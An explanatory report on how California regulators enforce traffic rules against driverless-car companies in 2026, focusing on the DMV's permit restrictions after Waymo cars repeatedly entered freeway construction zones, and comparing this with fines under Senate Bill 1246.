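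On 11 July 2026, ten days after the duties took effect, ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported that the city's first responders were still concerned about driverless cars blocking emergency routes, and that a supervisor wanted to fine the companies. It was too soon to tell whether the new duties were working.

On 30 September Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246, by Dave Cortese, which amends section 38751 and later replaces it, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). The bill is not an urgency measure, so the 2024 text remains in force through the end of 2026. A notice of noncompliance is not a fine, but from 2028 local authorities will be able to impose fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028*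 (2026).

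## What the DMV can do after a violation, and the first months of enforcement

After a notice of noncompliance, the DMV can question the manufacturer or restrict, suspend, or revoke its permit, but it cannot fine the company over the notice. In November 2026 it restricted Waymo's permits and barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in California.

### Questions to the company

After a notice arrives, the DMV reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the manufacturer must fix, according to Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman quoted by the Miami Herald. Under its deployment rules, the DMV can question a company in two ways.

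Under section 228.44, the DMV can send a Preliminary Information Notice asking for specific facts about an incident. It can do so in response to a notice of noncompliance or a credible report from a public agency, a member of the public or a "publicly accessible" platform. The DMV can therefore ask about a bystander's video, even though the video is not enough for a notice of noncompliance.

The manufacturer must make a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time. If the DMV believes there may be an imminent hazard, it can set a shorter deadline. The rule's examples include a fatal collision and a car running a red light.

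When the DMV asks about an incident, it can also require the company to identify every incident of the same type, explain the causes, supply video, name the software version and describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. An officer may see only one car run a red light, but the company can search its records for others that did the same.

Section 228.46 provides for a Request for Information, which asks for nearly the same information but requires a full description of the incident and all the factors that contributed to it. The names suggest that the preliminary notice normally comes first, but the rules do not require that order, and the DMV can act against a permit without sending either. If a company fails to answer or gives misleading information, the DMV can suspend its permit for that alone.

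### Restriction, suspension and revocation

In 2024 the Assembly committee had criticised the DMV's power to withdraw permits as "all-or-nothing". Section 228.22 now allows operational restrictions, which limit a permit without suspending it. The DMV can:

- reduce the number of vehicles a company runs in an area each day
- reduce the operational design domain, for example by area, type of road or weather
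- shorten the hours of operation
- require a test driver or support worker in the vehicle

Section 228.24 covers suspension and revocation, and it also lists restriction as an option. The DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice under this section, but it can act immediately on certain grounds, including an "imminent hazard". Section 228.26 gives the manufacturer a right to a hearing in both cases:

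| | Action on 30 days' notice | Immediate action |
|---|---|---|
| Typical grounds | An unreasonable risk of injury, a breach of the deployment rules, or no answer to the DMV's questions | An imminent hazard, false information about safety, or an open federal recall of the self-driving system |
| Deadline to request a hearing | 10 days after receiving the order, to be heard before it takes effect | 5 days after receiving the order |
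| When the DMV must hold the hearing | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request |
| Effect while the company waits | The DMV must postpone the order if it has not decided by the effective date | The order stays in force |

Neither list of grounds includes a set number of notices of noncompliance, which is consistent with the DMV's refusal to adopt a strike system. The DMV could use a series of notices as evidence that a fleet poses an unreasonable risk, but it would have to make that finding itself.

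The DMV's director hears the case or appoints a department officer or employee to hear it. A manufacturer facing an immediate suspension has to show why the suspension should not continue. Section 228.26 sets no similar test for an immediate restriction, so it is less clear what a manufacturer would have to prove to get one removed at a hearing.

A company can also get a restriction lifted without a hearing by submitting data that describes how it has corrected the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but Section 228.22 does not set a deadline for its decision.

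### No public count of notices

There appear to be no public figures on how many notices police have issued since 1 July 2026, which agencies issued them, for which violations, or with what result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often officers use the procedure.

The DMV may later publish figures on the notices. Before it adopted the rules, it listed notices among the new data that would replace disengagement reports. A raw count would be hard to interpret, since a growing fleet will probably receive more notices even if its driving does not get worse. But companies with deployment permits now have to report their mileage every quarter, so the DMV could calculate the number of notices per mile.

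### Waymo's first freeway pause

The best-documented case of enforcement since July concerns Waymo's driving on freeways. Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. The federal safety regulator, NHTSA, pointed to 13 cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in those months, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). The DMV later singled out incidents on 18 May.

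Waymo stopped its freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami that month while it worked on how its cars responded to construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The remedy was a software fix.

The DMV can immediately suspend vehicles for reasons that include an open recall of their self-driving system. There is no report that the DMV did so in June, and Waymo had already stopped carrying passengers on freeways.

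Waymo returned to the freeways in late July after what it described as software updates and other improvements, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), but the problem soon recurred.

### The November restriction

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives these dates, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places both incidents in the following week.

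Video of the Interstate 280 incident showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. Maxwell reported that the car had sped past other traffic, come dangerously close to a patrol car and switched on its turn signal as if to overtake. The Highway Patrol had not commented when her article appeared on 11 November.

That day the DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. The company could no longer carry passengers or test driverless vehicles on any California freeway, but it could keep operating on surface streets. The order became public on 17 November.

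Groveman told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. He said the attempt to pass the traffic break had also contributed to the order, and that the incidents had happened despite "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after 18 May. It is unclear whether the DMV had imposed those earlier restrictions or Waymo had adopted them itself.

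Waymo said that no one was hurt and that its cars did not hit anything. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. That description is hard to accept after a recall over the same kind of error five months earlier. The lack of injuries is also weak evidence of safety when cars are entering areas where road crews do not expect traffic.

The company then paused freeway rides in its other markets, although the DMV has no authority outside California. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported 13 operating areas in total, while Potter counted 15. Waymo continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

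To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway situations. This requires more than fixing the Route 101 error. The DMV did not give a timeline. As of early December, there were no reports that the DMV had lifted the restriction or that Waymo had resumed freeway rides elsewhere.

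Waymo had five days from receiving the order to request a hearing. If it received the order on 11 November and requested a hearing on the last day, the DMV would have had to hold it by 7 December. Waymo has not publicly said that it requested one. It has said only that it was working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway service.

### Which rule the DMV used

In the statements that the press quoted, the DMV did not name the section it relied on. Two provisions that use the phrase "imminent hazard" would have allowed it to restrict the deployment permit immediately. Section 228.22(c) allows the DMV to issue a "notice of immediate restriction", and section 228.24(b) allows it to suspend, revoke or restrict a permit immediately. Section 228.22 seems the more likely basis because it gives a limit by road type as an example, and a freeway ban is such a limit.

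Section 228.22(c) appears to contain a drafting error. It is part of the rules on deployment permits, but it requires a finding that the manufacturer's "testing on public roads" poses an imminent hazard, so a company could argue that it does not cover a commercial service. Section 228.24(b) refers to deployment and would avoid that argument. The choice between the two sections otherwise makes little practical difference, because under either one the company has five days to request a hearing and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The restriction on Waymo's testing permit would fall under the separate rules for testing.

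### No known link to a notice of noncompliance

Police could not have issued notices for the construction-zone incidents in April and May, because their power to do so began on 1 July. In November, the Highway Patrol officers on Interstate 280 could have issued a notice because they saw the Waymo's driving. An officer who saw the three cars enter the closure on Route 101 could have issued one too.

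There is no report that any officer issued a notice in either case. In the statements quoted, the DMV explained the restriction by referring to the incidents and did not mention a notice. Maxwell explained the notice procedure in her article about Interstate 280 but did not report that the Highway Patrol had used it. An undisclosed notice may exist, but the DMV did not need one to act.

The freeway case is therefore good evidence that the DMV will use its power to restrict permits. It does not show whether notices help the department find dangerous driving, because construction crews, Highway Patrol officers and a widely shared video had already drawn attention to these incidents. Notices would be more useful for violations that no one films.

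### Would a fine deter more?

Opponents of the 2024 amendment thought a notice alone was too weak, while Phil Ting expected companies to treat tickets as a cost of doing business.

Waymo's parking record supports Ting's view of small fines. Between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, the company's parking fines in San Francisco came to roughly $12,000 a week. Waymo could pay these fines and keep expanding, and it now provides more than half a million rides a week across the country. Its tickets rose along with use of the service, as Gazetteer SF noted, so the totals do not show whether each car parked better or worse.

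A permit restriction can cost far more. The DMV's order indefinitely stopped Waymo's freeway rides in two of its largest markets, which can make trips longer for riders who would normally take a freeway. There is no public estimate of the lost revenue. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in three other areas, which suggests that it took the order seriously, although it may have stopped them mainly because its cars had the same fault everywhere.

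The DMV can also limit a company's growth. According to Maxwell, Waymo plans to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. In California it would need the DMV's approval for new areas or vehicle models, and the DMV may refuse if the company has violated the state's autonomous vehicle law. A refusal could cost a growing company much more than a traffic fine.

Restrictions are poorly suited to minor violations. The DMV is unlikely to bar a company from freeways or shrink its fleet over one illegal U-turn. If the company also faces no fine, its incentive to avoid that U-turn depends on whether it expects the DMV to notice a pattern. The critics have a reasonable argument here, and the lack of published figures on notices strengthens it.

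Neither penalty will help much when a company does not know how to fix the fault. Waymo had already paused its freeway service and recalled its fleet over construction zones, and it had strong commercial reasons to avoid a second pause, but three of its cars still drove into a closure in November. Unlike a fine, which would have left Waymo's cars on the freeway, a restriction at least keeps cars away from the hazard while engineers work on the problem.

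### Arizona and Texas

Police in Texas and Arizona can ticket the owner of a driverless car, which in principle gives those states a penalty that California lacks for minor violations. There is little evidence on how often they do so.

In Austin, 64 of Waymo's 83 tickets came from one parking habit, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). The other 19 may have been for moving violations or other parking offences, so the power to cite the owner does not seem to have produced many moving citations in the city.

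More serious problems in both states involved federal regulators. Claims Journal reported that Waymo cars in Austin failed to yield to school buses, which drew the attention of local officials and NHTSA. Some of the construction-zone incidents behind the June recall happened in Phoenix. It is not clear whether police cited Waymo for any of these incidents, so they can't be used to judge whether citations changed how its cars drove. The documented remedy for the construction-zone fault was a recall and a software update, which a traffic court could not have ordered through an ordinary ticket.

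### California's new fine for blocking emergency crews

A later California bill, Senate Bill 1246, will let local authorities fine companies from 2028 if their driverless vehicles obstruct emergency responders for too long.

The $10,000 maximum is about 87 times Waymo's average San Francisco parking fine. It may give companies a stronger reason to keep enough staff nearby to move their cars quickly, which section 38751 does not require. It also lets a city respond to a single serious obstruction, whereas a permit restriction requires waiting for the DMV to find a pattern.

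If a robotaxi runs a red light without obstructing an emergency crew, the officer can still issue only a notice of noncompliance, because the new fine does not apply to moving violations by themselves.
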